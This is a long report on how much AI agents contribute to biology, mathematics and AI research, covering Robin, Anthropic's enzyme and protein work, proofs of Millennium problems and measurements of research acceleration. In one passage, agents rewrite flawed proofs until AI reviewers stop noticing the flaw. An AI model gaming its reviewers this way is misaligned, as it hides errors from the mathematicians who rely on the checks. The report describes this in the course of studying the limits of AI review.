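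FutureHouse's scientists asked Robin to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin drew on the literature to propose helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. It suggested a laboratory test of this ability and a list of drugs to try. People ran the test and gave the measurements to Finch, which found that a compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK had increased phagocytosis.

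Robin then proposed measuring which genes the compound had made more active. People also did that experiment, and Finch found higher activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, which suggested how the treatment might work. In another round of suggestions, Robin named ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors already use to treat glaucoma. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* reports that ripasudil and a second candidate, KL001, both worked in the laboratory. Ghareeb (2026) adds in *Robin* that the work included validation in human retinal cells.

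Finch can analyze the same data several times independently and look for a consensus, which reduces chance errors in individual runs but does not help if every run makes the same mistake. Clinical Laboratory International reported that human analysts confirmed the analysis, a check that does not depend on agreement between runs.

The Robin paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), claims full automation of "both hypothesis generation and data analysis" but calls the whole approach "semi-autonomous." Both descriptions fit, because the agents did most of the intellectual work inside the loop and people had to treat the cells and measure the effect before the loop could continue.

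The claim that Robin saves time by a factor of 200 can only apply to work on a computer, such as reading papers and analyzing data, because people still did the experiments at the usual pace. By Amdahl's law, the laboratory work limits the overall gain. If reading and analysis take 40 of a project's 100 days, doing them 200 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.7 times faster.

### A column that Kosmos overlooked

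Kosmos, a later system from Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, works for hours on a dataset and research goal that a scientist supplies. In one project, the scientist had to point out a data column that Kosmos had overlooked. This kind of mistake is hard to find by reading a report, because a reader can confirm that every calculation is correct and still miss what the agent never looked at. Someone who helped collect the data, or at least knows why each measurement is there, is much more likely to notice the omission.

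In 2025, independent scientists checked statements from Kosmos's reports and judged about 79 percent of them accurate, but only about 58 percent of those that combined results into an interpretation. The agent was therefore least reliable when interpreting results, the step where its conclusions are most likely to influence which experiment a laboratory pays for next.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

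In September 2026, Anthropic credited its agents with a discovery made with "only high-level direction from our scientists." The work came from a laboratory that the company had set up that spring, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic's researchers told Claude agents to search DNA databases for unusual enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

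One agent noticed short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. One gene makes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and the other makes a protein of unknown function. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic believed Claude was the first to recognize the repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system.

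People then did all the laboratory experiments, which suggest that the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what it does in nature. Anthropic published the results as a preprint and released remarks by Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, who called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

Days later, Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, challenged Anthropic's account. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said that his team had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched this work. Anthropic denied that Claude owed its discovery to the group.

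Mestre's team could have been first even if Claude found the system independently. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so more than one group could evidently reach such findings at about the same time. The agents could have used the Copenhagen findings only if those conversations had reached them, for example through Anthropic's training text. Anthropic could search its training data and the agents' records for signs of this, but outsiders can't, so an independent audit would be more convincing than a statement from either side.

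Scientists get better help from an agent when they share unpublished findings, but the company that runs the agent may now have a laboratory in the same field. Even if Anthropic kept the Copenhagen conversations entirely separate from its own research, the dispute may lead other scientists to tell Claude less.

### Why successful cases are weak evidence

Suppose 200 laboratories each ask an agent for a new drug candidate, and 5 percent get a promising result by luck. Ten laboratories could then announce a discovery, and someone who read only their reports would think the method worked very well. We need the results from the other 190 to judge it. The Co-Scientist and Robin teams also want agents to have access to negative results, which scientists often leave unpublished, according to Clinical Laboratory International. An agent that reads only about successes will have a distorted picture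 of what works, and so will its users.

Another Anthropic project, on protein design, better shows how often agents fail. Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. *Claude accelerates protein design*, published by Anthropic, reports success rates above 20 percent across 15 targets. For individual targets, the rate ranged from 90 percent to zero. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and Anthropic put the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent.

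People did little in that project after writing the prompt. Anthropic expects that expert protein designers would get even better results with Claude, especially if they gave it feedback along the way, which is plausible but untested. Such an improvement would be synergy, and the project offers an unusually good way to test for it. Experts, Claude, and experts with Claude could each design proteins for the same targets, and a laboratory could test them all without knowing who had designed which.

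Robin's case has no such comparison either. The experiment confirms that ripasudil affects cells, but it can't show what scientists would have done without the agents. The drug and research on ROCK blockers already existed, so a skilled eye researcher might have arrived at ripasudil with a few weeks of reading. It's also possible that nobody would have tried it for another ten years.

The effect on cells also doesn't establish that a drug will work as a treatment. A drug that helps retinal cells clear debris may not reach them in a living eye, may cause harm over years of use, or may not improve patients' sight. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in preclinical work and then failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or ineffective. Co-Scientist and Robin have so far produced good candidates, and trials in patients are needed to determine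 whether any of them is a medical discovery.

The published cases may understate what current agents can do. According to Nature Asia, Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7, models that were far behind the best ones by the time the papers appeared. Newer models probably propose better hypotheses, but the experiments still take just as long.

### What laboratory robots would change

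Testing a biological hypothesis requires cells, chemicals and somebody who can handle them, whereas a proof checker can test a mathematical argument on a computer. The trial with laboratory novices suggests that written advice cannot replace laboratory skill. Tests also cost money. If an agent proposes 1,000 drugs and a laboratory can afford to test ten, choosing those ten may be the most valuable decision in the project, and a scientist who knows which tests tend to mislead can improve the choice.

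Robots could take over much of the laboratory handling. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both teams published in *Nature* want to connect their agents to automated laboratories. A robot can work through the night and record every failed attempt, which would make negative results easier to share. Human selection would also matter less if tests became cheap enough for a laboratory to try all 1,000 drugs instead of a chosen ten.

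But robots can't make cells grow faster. In the liver study, the team placed young liver cells in tiny wells on day 10 of their development, added the drugs on day 13 and measured scarring at intervals between days 17 and 31. If each experiment takes the full 31 days and depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete only 11 in a year, however fast its agents work. Robots would let it test far more drugs in each round, which helps most when the agents have already identified what kind of drug to look for, but a surprising result that changes the question would still require another month-long experiment.

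Automation would also remove a safeguard that few people planned. At present, a person must agree to carry out any experiment an agent proposes, and can refuse if it looks dangerous or pointless. Anthropic's laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect people, and its scientists perform every experiment themselves. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment with appropriate safeguards, which would have to stop the experiments that a careful scientist would refuse to do.

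## Joint discoveries reported in mathematics

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, which is the main reason agents have got further on their own in mathematics than in other sciences. Mathematicians still take part in much of the work, and their contributions suggest what people can add to research when results are easy to check.

### What a proof checker can settle

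Most recent formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, point out that an AI system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it.

An agent that is usually wrong can still be useful if a computer can check its proofs. Suppose one in 100 of its attempts is correct and an expert needs two days to read each one. The expert would need 200 days on average to find a correct proof. If the agent can also write its proofs in Lean, the computer rejects the wrong ones and the expert reads only the one that passes.

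However, Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), people still have to make sure that this statement means what mathematicians set out to prove. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0, so Lean accepts n = 0 as proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. Statements about fluids or prime numbers rest on long chains of definitions, any of which could differ from what mathematicians expect in a similar way.

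A proof can also be valid without being new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

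### A workspace for mathematicians and agents

In Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Zheng and colleagues presented in May 2026, agents write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Both the mathematician and other agents check the proofs, and the system does not use Lean.

The mathematician talks mainly to a project coordinator, an agent that helps define the question and proposes goals. Once the mathematician approves the goals, the coordinator assigns each one to another agent, which can have further agents search the literature, run code or attempt proofs. The agents save their work in shared files and message one another. Work on each goal ends with a report whose margin notes show where claims came from and which steps are in doubt. The report is finished only when every AI reviewer has approved it. Failed attempts stay on record because knowing what does not work can help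 with the next attempt.

Mathematicians can redirect the agents without stopping them. In an example session, the user wants an upper limit on the area of a "sofa" that can get around both left and right corners in a corridor. The agents' first search program is too slow, and a reviewer agent keeps rejecting it. The coordinator asks the user for a better way to rule out cases. The user suggests one based on topology and tells the coordinator to try other methods too, while the existing work continues.

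### How Lackenby and the agents solved an open problem

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The problem concerns presentations, which describe a group by a set of generators and the equations they satisfy, called relations. Suppose a group has one generator, a, and the relations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1. These imply a² = 1, so the group has two elements. Without the first relation it would have six elements, and without the second it would have four.

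A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if dropping any one of its relations makes the group infinite. The presentation above does not meet this condition, but the same group has another presentation that does, with the single relation a² = 1. The problem is whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

Lackenby typed in the problem. The coordinator confirmed what it meant, then had some agents try to prove the conjecture and others try to disprove it. One group of agents ran a computer search and found two presentations that were not just finite. The agents noted that this did not disprove the conjecture, because the same groups might have other presentations that were. They were about to stop and submit a more precise conjecture, but a reviewer agent identified a method that might prove the original one. The agents wrote a proof using this method. A reviewer found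 a flaw in the proof, so it reached Lackenby marked as incorrect.

Lackenby read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy." When he read the reviewer's objection, he realized he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the agents wrote a complete proof. Lackenby then generalized the result, added examples and asked for one more review, which found two minor problems for him to fix.

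Lackenby completed a strategy that the agents had found but could not finish, and that he had not found himself. This looks like synergy, although nobody tested whether the agents would have filled the gap with more time. A system that showed its users only approved proofs would have hidden the agents' incomplete proof, and Lean would have rejected it. A checker helps mathematicians decide which proofs to trust, but they can also learn from a proof that fails.

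Lackenby thinks the system works best for people who know the field. Another early user, Gergely Bérczi, uploaded a note with background, known methods and ideas from his earlier work with another AI system. The agents found that one of his conjectures failed in the first two cases, corrected it and proposed proofs of two conjectures. Mathematicians were still reviewing these proofs in detail when Zheng and colleagues described them. The mathematician Semon Rezchikov valued the system partly because it helped him quickly rule out an idea that could otherwise have taken him a week.

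Zheng and colleagues chose these cases to show what the system can do, and they acknowledge that other users found it less effective. They also describe a weakness of AI review. When agents cannot repair a flaw in a proof, they occasionally rewrite the argument until the AI reviewers no longer notice the flaw. The proof is still wrong, and the error can be hard for people to find.

### An editable proof plan

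*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines collaboration with formal checking. An agent suggests several strategies, a mathematician picks one, and another agent turns it into a flowchart of smaller claims. The mathematician can edit a claim, have an agent prove it, or break it into simpler claims. Lean checks each step as the agents complete it, so people can concentrate on the plan.

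Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models perform in this system, not whether mathematicians do better with it. On 21 undergraduate-level problems, models were about twice as likely to produce a valid formal proof if they wrote an ordinary proof first. On two harder theorems about differential equations, the best models succeeded reliably when the formal statement was well-formed but failed when it was incompatible with their version of Lean. Translating a theorem into Lean can therefore be an obstacle even for a model that can prove it.

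### A benchmark result without a mathematician

The AI co-mathematician also scored 48 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. No mathematician helped it. Zheng and colleagues skipped the opening conversation, gave the system the single goal of solving each problem and allowed it up to 48 hours. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that the system's developers could not see them.

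The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 percent). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19 percent on its own. The difference comes from the scaffold and more computing, so it doesn't measure how well people and agents work together.

The score dates from May, so it may understate what newer systems can do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI credits the model with solving or making substantial progress on problems that had been open for decades.

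### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had constructed a whirl in a fluid that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

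OpenAI's staff started the project on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They tried all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they had separate groups of agents look for a proof and a disproof of the claim that the flow always stays smooth. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas, and passed these to other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

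People kept making decisions after they had set the question, so this was not quite autonomous research by the definition in the first section. They decided which problem should get more computing and which ideas to share, and left the mathematics to the agents. OpenAI did not report a comparable run without these interventions, so it is unclear how much they mattered.

According to Quanta Magazine, the underlying approach came from two other people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to build solutions with infinite speeds from an endless series of well-behaved layers. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. The agents had to find a construction in which the combined force was also smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

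The rumor turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked on related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denied having seen it, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Outsiders are no better able to settle this than the Copenhagen biologists' dispute with Anthropic.

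### The 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they covered 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9 percent of the problems. The model's actual success rate could be lower, because some results may be wrong, or higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor ones.

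It is unclear who chose all the problems. Some are famous, but others are so specific, or have answers so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, agents have already started to take over the first step of research, choosing the problem.

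Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) noticed a similar omission in August, when the company released ten results from Astra without saying how many other attempts had failed. A list of failures would show mathematicians which kinds of problems still require their work.

### What outsiders have checked

By early December, the largest claims had reached very different stages of verification:

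| Claim | Proof in Lean | Result of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | Yes | Code probably solves the problem, but does not match the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | About 42% of main results | Most still need checking; three withdrawn and 14 revised within days |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | Yes, about 1 million lines | Physicists accepted the formal statement |
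| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | Yes, about 17 million lines | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | Yes, but depends on unreleased numerical data | None reported by late November |

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, it also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors among the proofs that nobody has formalized.

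A formal proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has not checked the proof in the paper, which mathematicians study to learn why the result is true.

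People checked the formal statement more directly in the case of Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Five physicists outside the company confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right question. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which had not appeared in public by mid-November. They could still vouch for the result because comparing a statement with a problem takes much less work than following the whole proof.

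Lean cannot measure how much a result matters. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments.

### A proof that its author does not fully understand

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis is the most prominent case of a person and an AI solving a problem together. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the inputs for which the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, the count strays as little as possible.

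On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof. In a note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026), he said that he chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He said Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, and he warned that his summary of those parts might make no sense.

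Like OpenAI's staff, he influenced where the search went and left much of the detailed work to the AI. But he also had a mathematical reason for choosing the direction. His account can't show whether Claude would have chosen it without him, and nobody has published a comparison.

Specialists from two Lean organizations certified the proof a day later. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. The check therefore did not depend on how Alpöge or Claude worded the problem. Other programs then checked the proof itself.

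The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, whose rules date from before such systems existed. Mathematicians disagree about whether he should have published a proof he did not fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford called doing so "completely outrageous." Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him, arguing that Alpöge had found the proof and had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari thinks the work of understanding it can now begin.

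James Maynard of Oxford considers this work the main point. He was almost certain the proof was correct, but few mathematicians had doubted the hypothesis. They had hoped a proof would show why it was true and give them ideas to use elsewhere. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one.

### Which parts of mathematics remain human

Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of proof strategy to people because they think it depends most on mathematical taste. Lackenby's and Alpöge's projects fit this view, since both knew enough to recognize or choose a promising approach. Some manuscripts contain questions that nobody at OpenAI seems to have asked, which suggests that a model may be able to choose problems too. Choosing them well is harder, since a question may be open only because nobody cares about the answer. But the mathematicians also mentioned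 questions whose answers contradicted expert opinion, and those may be well worth asking.

Agents currently seem weaker at explaining proofs than at finding them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of OpenAI's manuscripts as AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who could not understand the solution to one of his favorite problems and said he would have rejected it as a journal editor. But the quality varies. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other work better, and Rezchikov preferred the AI co-mathematician's style of proof to that of every other model he had used. Poor explanations may therefore result more from how quickly companies publish than from limits on what agents can learn to do.

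The strongest evidence for a lasting human role concerns the development of new theories. For one prize problem, OpenAI's agents built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, and for the other they built on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s, which suggests that the agents mainly supplied labor for a program a person had started. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, has no such program, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off. If agents solve it soon without a human program to build on, the case for human theory-building will be much weaker.

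Some mathematicians worry more about AI companies' effect on their field than about the limits of agents. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. In Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI's results wiped out the research programs of many early-career mathematicians.

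In remarks quoted by Willison, Terence Tao noted that a mere rumor about someone's work can now lead a company to devote enormous computing power to the problem before the original project has matured. He fears that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Such secrecy would also hinder research by agents, because they found their Navier–Stokes proof with the help of a method that two people had chosen to publish.

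## How much of research people still do, according to usage records

Records of everyday work include projects that produced no results, unlike the reported discoveries in biology and mathematics. Some of these records come from a conference that required authors to declare what AI had done at each stage. The most detailed come from AI companies that track their own staff and agents.

### A conference for papers by AI

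Agents4Science, an online scientific conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as first author and allowed people to be co-authors. The organizers received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

Authors declared how much AI contributed to the hypothesis, the design and running of the experiments, the analysis and the writing. For each stage they chose one of four bands, from at least 95 percent human to at least 95 percent AI.

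| Declared contribution | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AI did at least 95% of every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| AI did most of every stage, but less than 95% of at least one | 33.4% | 40.4% |
| People did most of at least one stage | 43.3% | 44.7% |

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that better work tended to involve people more. But people did most of at least one stage about as often in accepted papers as in the others. Accepted papers were less likely to have been produced almost entirely by AI and more likely to include a modest human contribution. If this pattern is real, a little human involvement helped, but a lot did not help more.

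The pattern may also be due to chance, because 14.9 percent of the accepted papers is only about seven. About 12 percent of the almost fully automated submissions were accepted, compared with 21 percent of the others. A gap of this size would arise roughly one time in ten even if human involvement made no difference.

Even a real gap would not prove that people's contributions improved the papers. Researchers who know a field well may both intervene more and start with better questions, while those who let an agent do everything may have spent little time on the project. Acceptance also depended partly on three language models, which scored every submission from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went on to a human expert. Scores from one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed from the experts' scores by 2.73 points on average.

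The declarations are hard to interpret because there is no obvious way to measure a percentage of a hypothesis. Suppose a scientist spends an hour rejecting nine of an agent's ten ideas, and the agent then writes 3,000 lines of code to test the tenth. The scientist has contributed very little of the text but much of the judgment. Authors also had a reason to overstate the AI's part, since the conference asked for AI-led work, and researchers who do most of their own work had little reason to submit anything. AI did most of every stage in 57 percent of the submissions, but that sample represents people who wanted to try AI-led research, not scientists in general.

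Comparing the stages of the same papers avoids some of these problems. Authors reported more human involvement in the hypothesis and design than in the analysis and writing. One reason may be that the models lacked creativity or deep knowledge of the field, as several authors complained. People may have left too much of the writing to AI. In more than half of the submissions, an automatic checker found at least one reference that it could not match to a real publication. Some of these may have been real papers that the search missed, but authors also complained about invented references.

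Most of the accepted papers came from general-purpose models of 2025, and only about one in six involved a specialized research agent. If the conference were held today, it would probably receive papers from more capable systems and more work that people had delegated entirely to AI.

### What it means that Claude "leads" 26 percent

Anthropic's records are more recent and cover people whose job is research. In September 2026, the company published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people:

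- At AL3, "collaborates," AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads," AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use, with no person involved.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A task at AL4 is like a small delegated project, except that a person supervises it. So by the company's own count, about three quarters of the work was still either closely directed by people or done mostly by them, and people supervised the rest.

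According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

Anthropic's product therefore graded its own importance, and the separate grading models may also tend to overrate Claude. People could test this by grading a random sample of the tasks themselves. Work records also overrepresent activities that leave a trace, such as an agent's commands, which are all logged, and can miss others, such as two researchers dropping a bad idea over lunch.

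The rise from 1 to 26 percent may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. The index counts only work that reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved a quarter of all work into the count.

Even if the 26 percent figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and Claude now leads tasks that took 26 of those hours and collaborates on tasks that took 64. If all the tasks take as long as before, because people have to explain and supervise them, the project still takes 100 hours. If the tasks Claude leads take no time and the others take as long as before, the project takes 74 hours and is 1.35 times faster. If collaboration also halves the time for the 64 hours of work, the project takes 42 hours and is 2.4 times faster.

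Other shares are even worse measures of speed-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported a much higher figure in June, but that is a share of code, and Claude can write all the code for a project while a person chooses the question, designs the study and interprets the results.

As a rough measure of how much of this research concerns safety, Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part that AI drove. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so these shares do not directly measure the company's effort on safety.

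### How often agents need a person

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

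This figure leaves out failed tasks, so we can't use it to work out how often agents succeed alone. If agents succeed at 90 of 100 tasks and people step in on just over half of those 90, agents complete at most 44 tasks alone, or at most 19 if they succeed at only 40. An intervention could also be anything from a one-line answer to a complete change of plan. Better software could soon replace people if they mostly supply passwords and permissions, but if they mostly notice that an experiment is pointless, they are contributing research judgment that agents lack.

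Anthropic's October report on its own workplace found that agents' total working hours overtook those of employees in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* By August, the agents an employee directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employee worked. But agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include the waiting, they contain only about 1.2 hours of actual work.

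Infinitely fast agents would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while people responding twice as quickly would shorten it by two fifths. The second figure overstates the possible gain if employees leave sessions open while they do something more important.

People also spend more time managing agents. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* quotes an engineer who felt he was facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, although the report cautions that more code is not necessarily better code.

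Anthropic's hiring also suggests what it still wants from people. The share of juniors among new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 percent, and hiring managers now value autonomy and judgment above specific technical skills. Anthropic still hired more technical staff in total because it tripled in size within a year. The report draws on internal data and 17 interviews, and it covers lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, so it can't show exactly which research tasks people kept.

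### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

In September 2026, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Such a doubling is a threshold in its safety policy, and Cotra (2026) summarizes the two conditions for meeting it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

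Two months later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models.

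METR's overall estimate, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

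METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. If the company's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Employees told METR that most of this gain came from AI assistance rather than from research that agents did on their own. This is probably the best evidence so far that people and agents together can do AI research much faster than people with earlier tools. It supports part of Weston and Foerster's case. But it can't show that collaboration is faster than autonomy, because nobody ran the same company with agents alone. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Because the measure consists of well-specified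 tasks, it is weak evidence of whether the company now chooses better questions.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those who used the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They may have overestimated the gain, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. If they are right, a twelvefold increase in research effort makes progress only 1.7 to 2 times as fast, which implies an exponent m of 0.2 to 0.3 in the growth model.

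Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. He said publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

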